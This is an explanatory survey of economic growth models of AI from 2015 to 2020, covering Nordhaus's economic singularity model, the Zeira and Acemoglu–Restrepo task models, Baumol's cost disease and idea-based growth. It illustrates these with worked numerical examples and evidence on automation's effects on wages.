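# Economic growth models of AI, 2015–2020, and what later forecasters did with them

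## The growth theory that the AI models build on

Economic growth theory is the study of why output per person rises over the decades and how fast it can keep rising. A growth model is a small set of equations that link what an economy uses (workers, machines, knowledge) to what it produces. Between 2015 and 2020, a handful of economists added AI to such models. They asked whether machines that do people's work would leave the growth rate roughly unchanged, raise it a little or raise it without limit. They also asked how income would be divided between workers and the owners of the machines.

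Others had raised the question long before, without equations. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour, and in a 1965 book he said it would happen within twenty years. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite his failed forecast as a warning against predicting when such changes will happen. Also in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers built mathematical versions of Good's idea, but most did not explain how a self-improving machine would fit into an economy with wages, saving and investment.

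### The papers, in order

In 2015 William Nordhaus of Yale circulated a working paper on whether an "economic singularity" was near, his term for a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration of growth. He dated its start to when growth exceeds 20% a year. In his model computers replace labour, and computers, software and related equipment form a separate input, information capital. In 2016 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo circulated a task model, in which output combines many tasks and either labour or capital performs each one. The fraction of tasks that capital performs is the automated share, β. Research in their model also creates new tasks, in which people at first have an advantage over machines.

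The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017. The aim was to set a research agenda, according to the introduction to the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on the second morning. Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek spoke that afternoon on technology that replaces workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018), the chapter from the morning session, combined the task model with an older idea about slow-growing sectors, then extended the analysis to machines taking over research.

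The publication dates do not follow this order. Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper appeared in a journal in 2018, but Nordhaus's did not until 2021, after Trammell and Korinek had already summarised it in their survey. Forecasters began using the models in 2021, often with their own threshold for explosive growth, which they defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

### Output, income and saving

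A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. The most common form is the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). With α = 1/3, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26.

If firms compete for workers and machines, each unit of an input earns its marginal product, the amount one more unit would add to output. Under constant returns, these payments add up to total output. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the capital share is α, however many machines there are. With α at about one third, owners of capital get about $33 of every $100 of output.

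The A in front is total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody observes it directly. Economists measure its growth as whatever more capital and more labour fail to account for:

TFP growth = g_Y − α·g_K − (1 − α)·g_L

where g is a growth rate. If output and capital both grow by 3% a year and labour by 1%, TFP grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67 = 1.33%. A leftover of this kind picks up more than inventions. In a rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, credits 0.3 of the 1.3 points of yearly TFP growth to a better allocation of resources, pointing to the decline in discrimination against women and Black Americans at work. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, as are all the Joneses below who appear alone.)

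Capital builds up out of saving. The AI papers mostly assume a fixed saving rate s, so that

next year's K = (1 − δ)·K + s·Y

where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Take capital of 300, output of 100, a saving rate of 21% and wear of 5%. Investment is 21 and wear is 15, so capital grows by 6, or 2%. Now double capital to 600 and leave labour and technology alone. Output goes up only to 126 and investment to about 26.5, while wear goes up to 30, and the capital stock shrinks. Saving cannot keep this economy growing by itself; something has to keep raising A. When A does rise, the extra output pays for extra capital, so output per worker grows faster than TFP. The long-run rate is g_A/(1 − α), which is 2% for TFP growth of 1.33%.

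### How easily machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input or task replaces another. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by σ%. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero. In one of Trammell and Korinek's two historical examples, food and other goods replace each other poorly, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. In the other, factory goods and handmade goods replace each other well, so people spent a larger share on factory goods as these became plentiful.

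To work with σ, economists use a production function that holds it constant:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Many papers report ρ instead of σ. ρ is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ = 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case) and positive when σ is above 1. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is a/(1 − a) times (K/L)^ρ. An example economy starts with one unit of each input and a = 1/3, so output is 1 and capital earns a third of it. Capital then increases.

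| σ | Capital share, capital doubled | Output, capital doubled | Capital share, capital × 100 | Output, capital × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.20 | 0.5% | 1.49 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.26 | 33% | 4.64 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.30 | 83% | 16.0 |

The three cases differ little when capital doubles but greatly when it rises a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5, output can never pass 1.5, however many machines the economy accumulates, and nearly all income goes to the scarce workers. At σ = 2, output rises sixteenfold and capital takes five-sixths of it. Wages still quadruple, because workers now receive a sixth of 16, which is four times the two-thirds of 1 they received before. Labour's share of income can therefore collapse while pay rises, and both happen in several of the AI models.

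Trammell and Korinek's survey reported estimates of σ between capital and labour in the real economy that were well below 1. In the NBER version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) claim only that σ is not above 1 today. Either way, the question about AI is whether it could raise σ. The same letter is also used for how easily one task replaces another, or one consumer good another, and an estimate for capital and labour cannot be used for those.

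### The Kaldor facts

In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the regularities that he thought a theory of growth should start from. He said that output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the split of income between profits and wages show no trend. Kaldor called these "stylized facts" and did not commit himself to their historical accuracy (Smith 2019, *The Great Ratios in economics*). Robert Solow, whose growth model became the textbook one, later hinted in a joke that they might not be facts.

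The Kaldor facts have mostly held up. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) found that flat trends describe most of the postwar data for the United States and the United Kingdom reasonably well. Their American figures are also consistent with each other. Capital is worth 2.89 times yearly GDP and earns a gross return of 11.1%, which implies a capital share of 32%, consistent with the labour share of 68%. But growth in output per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the American labour share has fallen since 1990.

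With σ below 1, a stable capital share needs explaining. Capital per worker has grown for well over a century, so by the first row of the table capital's share should have fallen a long way. The standard explanation is that technology has acted as if it multiplied workers. Output is then F(K, B·L), where B is the effectiveness of each worker. If B grows by about 2% a year, effective labour grows as fast as capital and the shares stay constant.

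Automation makes the puzzle harder. Machines have been taking over human work since the spinning jenny, yet for most of the twentieth century neither the growth rate nor the capital share rose. The simplest models of automation imply that both should have. If automating a task only moves weight from labour to capital, the capital share α rises, and so does growth, which equals g_A/(1 − α). Raising α from 1/3 to 1/2, for example, increases growth from 2% a year to 2.67%. Aghion and colleagues make this objection to Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, from which the task models descend. The objection is serious because, according to Herrendorf and colleagues, economists treat consistency with Kaldor's list as the minimum for a credible growth model. If a model wrongly implies that two centuries of automation should have caused an explosion in growth, it gives little reason to trust the explosion it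 predicts from AI. A model of automation therefore needs an offsetting force. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the creation of new tasks, and Aghion and colleagues use William Baumol's cost disease.

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth, such as live entertainment, take a growing share of spending. The mechanism is easiest to see with σ = 0. Suppose 100 workers can each make one shirt or give one haircut a day, and people want exactly one haircut per shirt. Half the workers do each job, producing 50 pairs a day. If a machine then lets each shirtmaker produce ten shirts a day, about 9 workers make shirts and 91 cut hair, and output rises 82%, to about 91 pairs. Another tenfold improvement in shirtmaking raises output only 9%, to about 99 pairs.

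Because all the workers earn the same wage, the haircutters' share of spending has risen from 50% to 91% to 99%. The sector that improved has shrunk to a tiny share of spending, much as farming has in rich countries. Growth ends up depending on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

A weak link is an essential task that limits total output, however much of the other tasks gets done. Weak links exist whenever σ between tasks is below 1, though the limit sets in more gradually than in the example of haircuts and shirts. They may also explain how automation could go on for two centuries without capital taking all the income. Machines make the automated goods so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them.

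### When output is proportional to capital

The AK model, Y = A·K, is at the opposite extreme and leaves out labour entirely. A is now output per unit of capital, and growth is s·A − δ. With the earlier numbers (A = 1/3, saving of 21%, wear of 5%), growth is 7% − 5% = 2% a year, the same as before. But when capital doubles to 600, output also doubles, to 200. Investment is then 42 and wear is 30, so capital still grows by 2%. Because output isn't limited by the supply of workers, saving alone sustains growth indefinitely, and a higher saving rate raises growth permanently.

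The AK model describes the past badly. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, pointed out that American growth rates show no large lasting changes. The factors that drive growth in a model must therefore show no such changes either, or their changes must cancel out, and he argued that many AK-style models fail that test. The model matters for AI because, if machines could do every task, labour would drop out of the production function and leave something like Y = A·K. Better machines would then raise A, and with it the growth rate. At A = 1/2, the same economy grows by 5.5%. If A keeps rising, growth rises without limit. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, to distinguish it from Type II, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody takes infinite output literally, so the practical question is whether an economy could follow such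 a path for a while before land, energy or something else stopped it.

### Where new ideas come from

The model so far doesn't explain why A rises. Paul Romer's 1990 theory, which won him a Nobel Prize in 2018, attributes the rise to new ideas. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more researchers can make everyone richer by adding to it.

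The idea production function links research to the flow of new ideas. In its basic form it is

new ideas per year = θ·R·A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, A is now the stock of ideas and θ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the finding of new ideas. Between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers, but with diminishing returns. Below 0, each new idea makes the next one harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, θ·R·A^(φ−1).

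Romer's model has φ = 1. The A then drops out and growth is θ·R, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. Jones (1998) notes in *Growth* that with a growing population, the growth rate itself grows exponentially in Romer's case. But the number of researchers rose enormously over the twentieth century and growth did not. Jones (1995) used this conflict in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* to argue for a modified version of the model.

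Jones's change was to let φ fall below 1. Ideas then grow at a constant rate only if R rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, that is, if n = (1 − φ)·g_A, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Turned round:

g_A = n/(1 − φ)

With the number of researchers growing by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year if φ = 0.5, by 1% if φ = 0 and by a third of a percent if φ = −2. Growth is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, and it falls towards zero if the number of researchers stops growing. A one-time shift of people into research makes the economy richer but does not raise its long-run growth rate. But if φ is above 1, even a constant number of researchers produces a Type II explosion.

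The evidence puts φ well below 1. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that the density of transistors on computer chips had grown by a steady 35% a year for decades, but that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end as in the early 1970s. If φ were 1, chip progress would have sped up eighteenfold. Their figures imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the American economy as a whole. At −2, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as many researchers to keep ideas growing at the same rate. That estimate depends on how one counts researchers, and Jones suspects that the usual counts miss a good deal, such as the effort of starting new firms.

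American income per person has nonetheless grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, far faster than population growth could support under these estimates. For the period since 1950, Jones attributes only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points to population growth. He attributes another 0.7 to a rising share of people working in research, 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.3 to better allocation of resources and 0.2 to more people in work. None of the last four sources can keep rising forever, and schooling has already levelled off.

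## Nordhaus's model of computers replacing labour

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Computer scientists who expected a singularity extrapolated that trend and assumed that the economy would follow. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked what would have to be true for them to be right. Consumers need physical goods such as food as well as information, and nearly all production also needs labour, energy and materials. His answer therefore depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs.

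Nordhaus (2017), a revision under the same title, states the claim most precisely. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information and everything else is above 1 in either production or consumption, cheaper computing raises growth, perhaps enormously, but only substitution in production can raise it without limit. If σ is below 1 in both, further progress in computing eventually has no effect on the economy.

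Nordhaus's set-up builds on Herbert Simon's. In a 1965 book, Simon predicted that computers would do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without much acceleration. He assumed that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant. Nordhaus dropped that assumption and concluded that if computers did become that capable, productivity growth would probably accelerate more than Simon expected.

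### Three cases

Output in the model comes from information capital K and labour L:

Y = F(A·K, L)

A is the quality of the capital, and it improves at a constant rate h. The product A·K is effective capital, so a computer that is twice as good counts as two computers. The saving rate s and the rate of wear δ are constant, as before. Nordhaus folds every other input into L, and nothing in the model makes workers themselves more effective. Growth is then

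g_Y = α·(h + g_K) + (1 − α)·n

where α is capital's share of income and n is the growth rate of labour. Since effective capital grows faster than labour, σ determines what happens to α, and α determines what happens to growth.

With σ = 1, α stays fixed. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, and putting g_K = g_Y into the formula gives

g_Y = n + h·α/(1 − α)

If capital improves by 10% a year and earns a third of income, output per head grows by a steady 5% a year. If it earns only 5% of income, the same technical progress raises output per head by about half a percent a year. Nordhaus therefore thought that charts of computing speed were a poor guide to economic growth, because even very rapid progress in a small part of the economy has a small effect on the whole.

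With σ below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero as machines become abundant. Output then grows only as fast as labour, and growth per head falls to zero. This happens partly because the model leaves out any progress that makes workers more effective. When Trammell and Korinek restate the model, they let workers' effectiveness grow at its own rate, and growth in output per head then settles at that rate, provided the economy saves enough. Cheap computing doesn't reduce growth in this case, but it eventually stops adding to it.

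With σ above 1, capital's share tends to 1 and output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = c·A·K, where c is a constant. This is the AK model with an A that keeps improving. Capital grows at s·Y/K − δ, so

g_Y = h + s·c·A − δ

The term s·c·A grows at rate h. At 10% a year, it doubles about every seven years. The result is a Type I explosion, because output is invested in machines that produce more output, and each year's machines are better than the last.

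The economist Robin Hanson, in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, pointed out that, oddly, growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Earlier models of runaway growth relied on existing knowledge producing new knowledge ever faster. In Nordhaus's model, technology improves at a constant 10% a year, and growth accelerates because the economy shifts towards the input that is improving.

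A rise in σ can lift growth permanently even if A doesn't improve, and Trammell and Korinek separate the two effects. Suppose workers' effectiveness grows by 2% a year, people save 20% of output, and a unit of capital by itself yields half a unit of output a year. Ignoring depreciation, capital can then grow by 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% a year. The scarcity of labour holds growth to 2% while σ is below 1, but growth moves towards 10% once σ is above 1.

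### The simulation

Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he simulated the model to see whether the acceleration would take millennia. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It crosses 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share passes 80%. If capital improves more slowly, the acceleration takes much longer.

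A worked example shows why the wait is so long. It uses the economy from the earlier table, where there is one unit of each input and capital earns a third of output, with σ set at 1.25.

| Effective capital | Output | Capital share | Wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 67% | 16 |
| 32,768 | 412 | 80% | 123 |

Effective capital has to rise almost 33,000-fold to bring capital's share to 80%. That takes 74 years at 15% annual growth (10% from better machines and the rest from more of them) and 57 years at 20%. At the start, machines are poor replacements for people. With no workers, this economy would produce 1/243 of its normal output, or nothing if σ were at or below 1.

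The date is also very sensitive to σ. With effective capital growing by 15% a year, capital's share reaches 80% after about 30 years if σ is 2, but only after about 164 years if σ is 1.1. Nordhaus thought that σ between capital and labour could not be reliably distinguished from 1 on the available evidence. The simulation therefore shows that an explosion could happen within a human lifetime on assumptions that are not absurd, but it can't be used to predict the date.

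### Why wages rise

By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though labour's share of income is falling towards zero. With this kind of production function, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ, which is 0.8 here. When output per worker rises 32-fold, wages rise 16-fold and labour's share halves, as in the third row of the table.

In any model with only two inputs, capital and labour, and constant returns, more capital never lowers the wage. As machines become more plentiful, each extra one adds a little less to output, so payments to the existing machines fall. Payments to capital and labour still add up to output, so total wages rise by the same amount. The wage stays unchanged only if machines replace workers perfectly, because then each extra machine adds as much to output as the one before it.

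The argument fails if production needs a third input that machines cannot increase. In Hanson's 2001 model, machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, and production also needs land. In Trammell and Korinek's version of that model, a growing number of machines share a fixed supply of land with people, and wages fall to zero.

Wages can fall even in a model without land if better technology draws capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek give an example with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one in which people use equipment. When robots improve and the equipment doesn't, investors move capital into robots, leaving each worker with less equipment. If a third of the human sector's income goes to equipment, wages fall unless workers' own effectiveness grows at least half as fast as robots improve. With robots improving by 10% a year and workers by 2%, wages fall by about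 3% a year. In Nordhaus's model, the same 10% improvement makes wages soar because it applies to all capital, including the equipment people use.

Nordhaus's equations imply that the return on capital and real interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, although he writes that they would fall to zero. The return is capital's share multiplied by output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. With σ above 1, the share rises towards 1 and output per unit of capital eventually rises without limit. In Trammell and Korinek's account, interest rates rise for this reason. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which adapts Nordhaus's tests and adds others, treats higher real interest rates as a sign that a transformation is coming.

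In Nordhaus's model, nearly all income ends up with the owners of capital, so living standards depend heavily on who owns it. Nordhaus points out that people own companies, directly or through governments and other institutions, so average income rises rapidly with output. He leaves the distribution of that income to politics, taxes and inheritance.

### Skilled and unskilled workers

The model described so far treats all workers as the same, but Nordhaus also considered an economy in which information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers and an imperfect one for skilled workers. Firms will then pay unskilled workers no more than a machine costs for the same work, so their wage falls with the price of computing. If income support means they won't work below a certain wage, they leave the labour market altogether once their wage would fall below it.

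The numbers in the table also apply if the first input combines machines with unskilled workers and the second is skilled workers. By the last row, skilled wages have risen 123-fold, unskilled wages have fallen by 97%, and total output has risen more than 400-fold.

Nordhaus's precedent for computers replacing labour is the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", people who were paid more because they could add several columns of figures at once. Mechanical calculators ended the demand for their skill.

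Nordhaus then reversed the example: computers might replace doctors and teachers but not manual workers. Skilled workers can take unskilled jobs more easily than unskilled workers can take skilled ones, so the displaced professionals would move into manual work, and the economy would again have one kind of labour. Wages would rise as in the original simulation and be far more equal than in the first version of the example. Cheap computing therefore widens or narrows the pay gap depending on whose work it replaces, and the model does not predict which group that will be.

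### The consumer's side

Cheap computing could also change growth through what people buy. In this version there are two goods, information and handicrafts, and producers make both from the same bundle of inputs. Productivity grows at rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts, and σ now measures how readily consumers swap one good for the other. As information gets cheaper people buy more of it, but whether they spend more on it depends on σ. The ratio of information's share of spending to handicrafts' share grows each year by

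(σ − 1)·(h₁ − h₂)

When σ is below 1, the ratio falls, which is Baumol's cost disease. When σ is above 1, spending shifts towards the fast-improving good and overall growth rises, which Nordhaus called "Baumol's cost euphoria".

Nordhaus's example is computers, which made up about 2.0% of American consumer spending in 2000. Over roughly a decade, their price fell by about 10% a year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25, their share should grow by 0.25 × 10% = 2.5% a year and reach 2.6% after ten years, which is almost exactly what happened. The effect on total growth was tiny. With 10% productivity growth, computers add 0.20 points to consumption growth at a 2.0% share of spending and 0.26 points at 2.6%. At that pace, they would need more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Across consumer spending as a whole, Nordhaus found a slight tendency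 for goods whose relative prices fell to lose share.

The 2017 revision concludes that demand cannot produce a singularity even if σ is well above 1. Consumption growth on the demand side of the model is an average of the two goods' productivity growth rates, weighted by spending, so it cannot exceed the faster of the two. As information's share of spending approaches 100%, growth levels off at information's rate of 10% a year.

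The model has no feedback loop from output to capital. A better games console gives its owner more to enjoy, but it does not help build consoles. In Trammell and Korinek's version, inputs also grow, at a rate that consumers' choices do not affect, and this adds to consumption growth. If inputs grow by 3% a year and computing becomes 10% cheaper each year, consumption growth could climb from near 3% to 13%. Consumption would then double about every six years. Living standards would change enormously, but the growth rate would stay constant.

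### What the model leaves out

Nordhaus counts land, energy and materials as part of "labour", so a σ above 1 means that information can replace those too. He defended this by pointing out that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. That fall is evidence that computing can run on little energy, but it does not show that computing can replace the energy that heats a house or the land that grows wheat.

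The model also leaves out research. Nordhaus assumes that capital improves at a fixed rate, h, of 10% a year. If AI sped up invention, h would rise, and the explosion would come sooner than in the simulation.

AI also does not change σ within the model, although arguably the main thing AI does is make machines better at replacing people. Trammell and Korinek read the model as one in which AI raises σ from outside the model. Nordhaus saw no reason for σ to stay constant, and he thought it had probably been higher in recent decades than before. But none of his equations relates σ to what machines can do, so the model cannot be used to calculate how a new ability, such as writing software, would change σ.

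That gap comes from describing all work with a single number. Nordhaus wrote that a singularity would require AI to take on every human activity, from solving equations to reading bedtime stories to children. He also noted that output per pilot doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Both remarks are about particular tasks, some of which machines take over completely and others not at all, but his equations have only a smooth trade-off between capital and labour. He discussed Acemoglu and Restrepo's race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones, and argued that superintelligent machines would win it by taking over the work of automation itself. He made that argument in words rather than equations, and called it highly speculative.

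## Automation as machines taking over tasks

Progress in AI has an obvious place in a task model, because it adds to the list of tasks that machines can do.

### Zeira's model

Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used the idea of machines taking over tasks in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, not to study AI. His later paper *Machines as Engines of Growth* traces the idea to work that David Champernowne and H. J. Habakkuk published in the early 1960s. In the 1998 model, machines save labour but require more capital, so firms profit from them only where labour is expensive. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and does one worker's job. A firm will buy it if it pays its workers $40,000, but not if it pays them $5,000. Productive countries therefore mechanise and pull further ahead.

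Later writers mostly use a simplified version by Aghion and colleagues, in which output combines n tasks:

Y = A·X₁^α₁·X₂^α₂·…·Xₙ^αₙ

The exponents measure how much each task matters, and they add up to 1. One worker produces one unit of a task. Once someone has invented a machine for the task, one unit of capital can produce it instead. Let α be the sum of the exponents of the automated tasks. If all tasks matter equally, α is simply the automated share, β. Apart from a constant, the equation then reduces to

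Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, except that α now depends on what machines can do. Capital's share of income is still α. With A growing at rate g, the earlier formula for long-run growth still holds:

growth per worker = g/(1 − α)

The division by 1 − α comes from saving. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which eventually pays for 1% more capital, which raises output by another α%, and so on. The sum 1 + α + α² + … equals 1/(1 − α). With technology improving by 1% a year:

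| Automated share (α) | Growth per worker | Years for output per worker to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1/2 | 2% | 35 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 14 |

The model conflicts with the Kaldor facts because it requires capital's share and growth to rise together, and for most of the twentieth century neither rose. A slowdown in technology could have offset the acceleration, since growth stays at 2% if the rate of technological progress, g, falls from 1.33% to 1% while capital's share, α, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But labor's share of national income would still have fallen by 17 percentage points, which would be visible in the statistics.

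### The race between automation and new tasks

The economist Wassily Leontief once compared workers to horses, which engines had made redundant early in the twentieth century. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) answer that people, unlike horses, are good at new and more complex work. In their model, the creation of such work can offset the loss of existing tasks to machines.

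All tasks can be placed on a line from the oldest to the newest. The newest is at point N and the oldest still in use is at N − 1, so the line always has length one. Machines can do every task up to a point I, the automation frontier, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. People are more productive in newer tasks than in older ones.

Suppose the line runs from 9.0 to 10.0 and the frontier is at 9.4. Machines do 40% of tasks and people do 60%. If inventors push the frontier to 9.5, the automated share rises to 50%. If they then create new tasks up to 10.1, the oldest tasks, from 9.0 to 9.1, drop out of use. Machines now do the tasks from 9.1 to 9.5 and people do those from 9.5 to 10.1, so the automated share is back at 40%.

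When N and I advance at the same pace, growth is steady and automation can continue forever without raising capital's share. If people are 2% more productive in each year's new tasks than in the previous year's, output per worker grows by 2% a year.

Nothing so far makes automation and the creation of new tasks proceed at the same pace. In the full model, a fixed number of scientists choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones, depending on which is more profitable. If a worker can do a task for $100 and a machine could do it for $80, inventing the machine is worth up to $20 each time someone needs the task done. If automation elsewhere lowers wages by 10%, the worker's cost drops to $90 and the inventor's reward halves. Lower wages also make new tasks that need people cheaper to carry out, so inventing such tasks becomes more profitable. Scientists switch to creating tasks,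 and the automated share gradually falls back. This can happen without an outright fall in wages, as long as they fall relative to the cost of capital after adjusting for how much each worker produces.

### When the correction fails

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation and the creation of new tasks stay in balance only if capital is not too cheap. If the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages, the economy eventually automates every task, because machines undercut people even in the newest tasks, which people do best, and inventors gain nothing from creating new tasks for people. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the AK model, and growth depends on saving.

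The outcome also depends on the kind of shock. After a one-off burst of automation, incentives bring the economy back to its old labour share. But if automation becomes permanently easier to invent, the economy settles at a new balance in which people do fewer tasks and receive a smaller share of income. AI could be either kind of shock. A batch of new products for particular jobs would be a one-off burst, while a general method for automating whatever comes next would be a permanent change, after which the labour share in the model would not return to its old level.

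Even where the correction works, it may leave too much work automated. Firms respond to the wages they pay, and some of those wages are higher than what the workers could earn elsewhere, for example because of unions. Firms then automate work that people could do at a lower cost to society. Inequality can also widen during the adjustment. In a version of the model with skilled and unskilled workers, it rises during bursts of automation and during bursts of new tasks, because skilled workers are the first to benefit from new work.

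Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call the self-correcting force powerful in a research brief with the same title as the article, but say there is "no guarantee" that it is powerful enough.

### Three effects on the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo later named three effects in the model. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks people were doing. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production makes the economy richer and people spend more on everything, including work machines can't do. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks bring people back into production.

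Automation both displaces workers and raises productivity, and which effect is larger depends on how much money the machine saves. A worked example uses the simple Zeira economy with a labour share of two thirds. Firms automate 1% of all tasks, and the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed.

| Machine's cost as a share of the worker's | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Change in total wages |
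|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.5% | −0.8% |
| 10% | +2.3% | −1.5% | +0.8% |

Displacement is the same in every row because people lose the same tasks. In this economy, wages rise immediately only if the machine does the work for less than about 22% of the worker's cost.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the technology in the top row "so-so" automation. It is just good enough for firms to adopt and barely better than the people it replaces. Their examples include self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus. A mediocre machine is therefore worse for workers than a brilliant one that takes the same jobs. (Acemoglu's 2024 forecast of what AI would add to growth also starts from the cost savings on each task.)

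The table describes only the short run. Automation raises the return on capital, so people build more machines, which make the remaining workers more productive. Once the return has fallen back to its old level, wages in this economy are higher than before in all three rows, though labour's share of income is permanently lower. The long-run equations leave out how long this adjustment takes, though it matters a great deal to the people affected.

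### The American record, 1947–2017

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019) used these definitions to explain the growth of total wages per head of population in the United States. Nobody records which tasks machines took over, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred this from changes in labour's share of income in about 60 industries. They subtracted the change expected from movements in wages and the cost of capital, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.8 between capital and labour, and used the remainder to measure tasks moving between people and machines. They counted a negative remainder for an industry over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

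| Yearly contribution to wages per head | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.3% |

For forty years, displacement and reinstatement cancelled each other almost exactly, as they do on the model's balanced path. Over the next thirty, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the difference reduced demand for labour by about 10% in total. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labour demand by about 1.1% a year.

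Weaker productivity growth was a larger cause of the slowdown in wages, however. Growth in total wages fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods, and weaker productivity growth accounts for about 0.9 of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect a connection to automation, since much of the recent automation may have been "so-so", meaning that it replaced workers but raised productivity only slightly. But they measured the productivity effect for the whole economy, so it also includes slowdowns with other causes.

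When an industry automates some jobs and creates others within the same five-year period, the measure captures only the difference, so both effects are probably larger than the table shows. The measure can also count as automation anything else that lowers labour's share, such as moving work abroad or firms gaining the power to charge higher prices.

Research on industrial robots gives more direct evidence of displacement. *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, a survey published by BBVA OpenMind, describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.37 percentage points and wage growth by 0.73%. A similar study of six European countries found that the share fell by 0.16 to 0.20 points. In Germany, robots cost manufacturing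 jobs but did not reduce employment overall, and a comparison of several countries found no effect on total employment. Machines displace people, but whether other work makes up for it varies from place to place. Restrepo's (2024) review of this literature, *Automation*, found wide support for the task models but called it qualitative, as the studies confirm the direction of the effects better than their size.

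### Will new tasks keep pace?

David Autor and three colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while inventions that create work for people had not become more effective. This agrees with the decomposition but fits poorly with the idea that the process corrects itself. When labour's share fell, inventors should have turned to new tasks, but reinstatement instead weakened over thirty years. A defender of the model could reply that automation had become permanently easier to invent, in which case a lower labour share is the new balance. The data can't distinguish that explanation from a correction that is slow or too weak.

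Some versions of the theory are more optimistic. In *Automation and unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2024) let the number of labour tasks keep growing as workers specialise, and find that the unemployment caused by automation converges to zero. But they assume the new labour tasks, and labour's share of income can still fall even if everyone finds work. According to BBVA OpenMind's survey, the constant share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model "relies entirely" on new labour-intensive tasks continuing to arrive.

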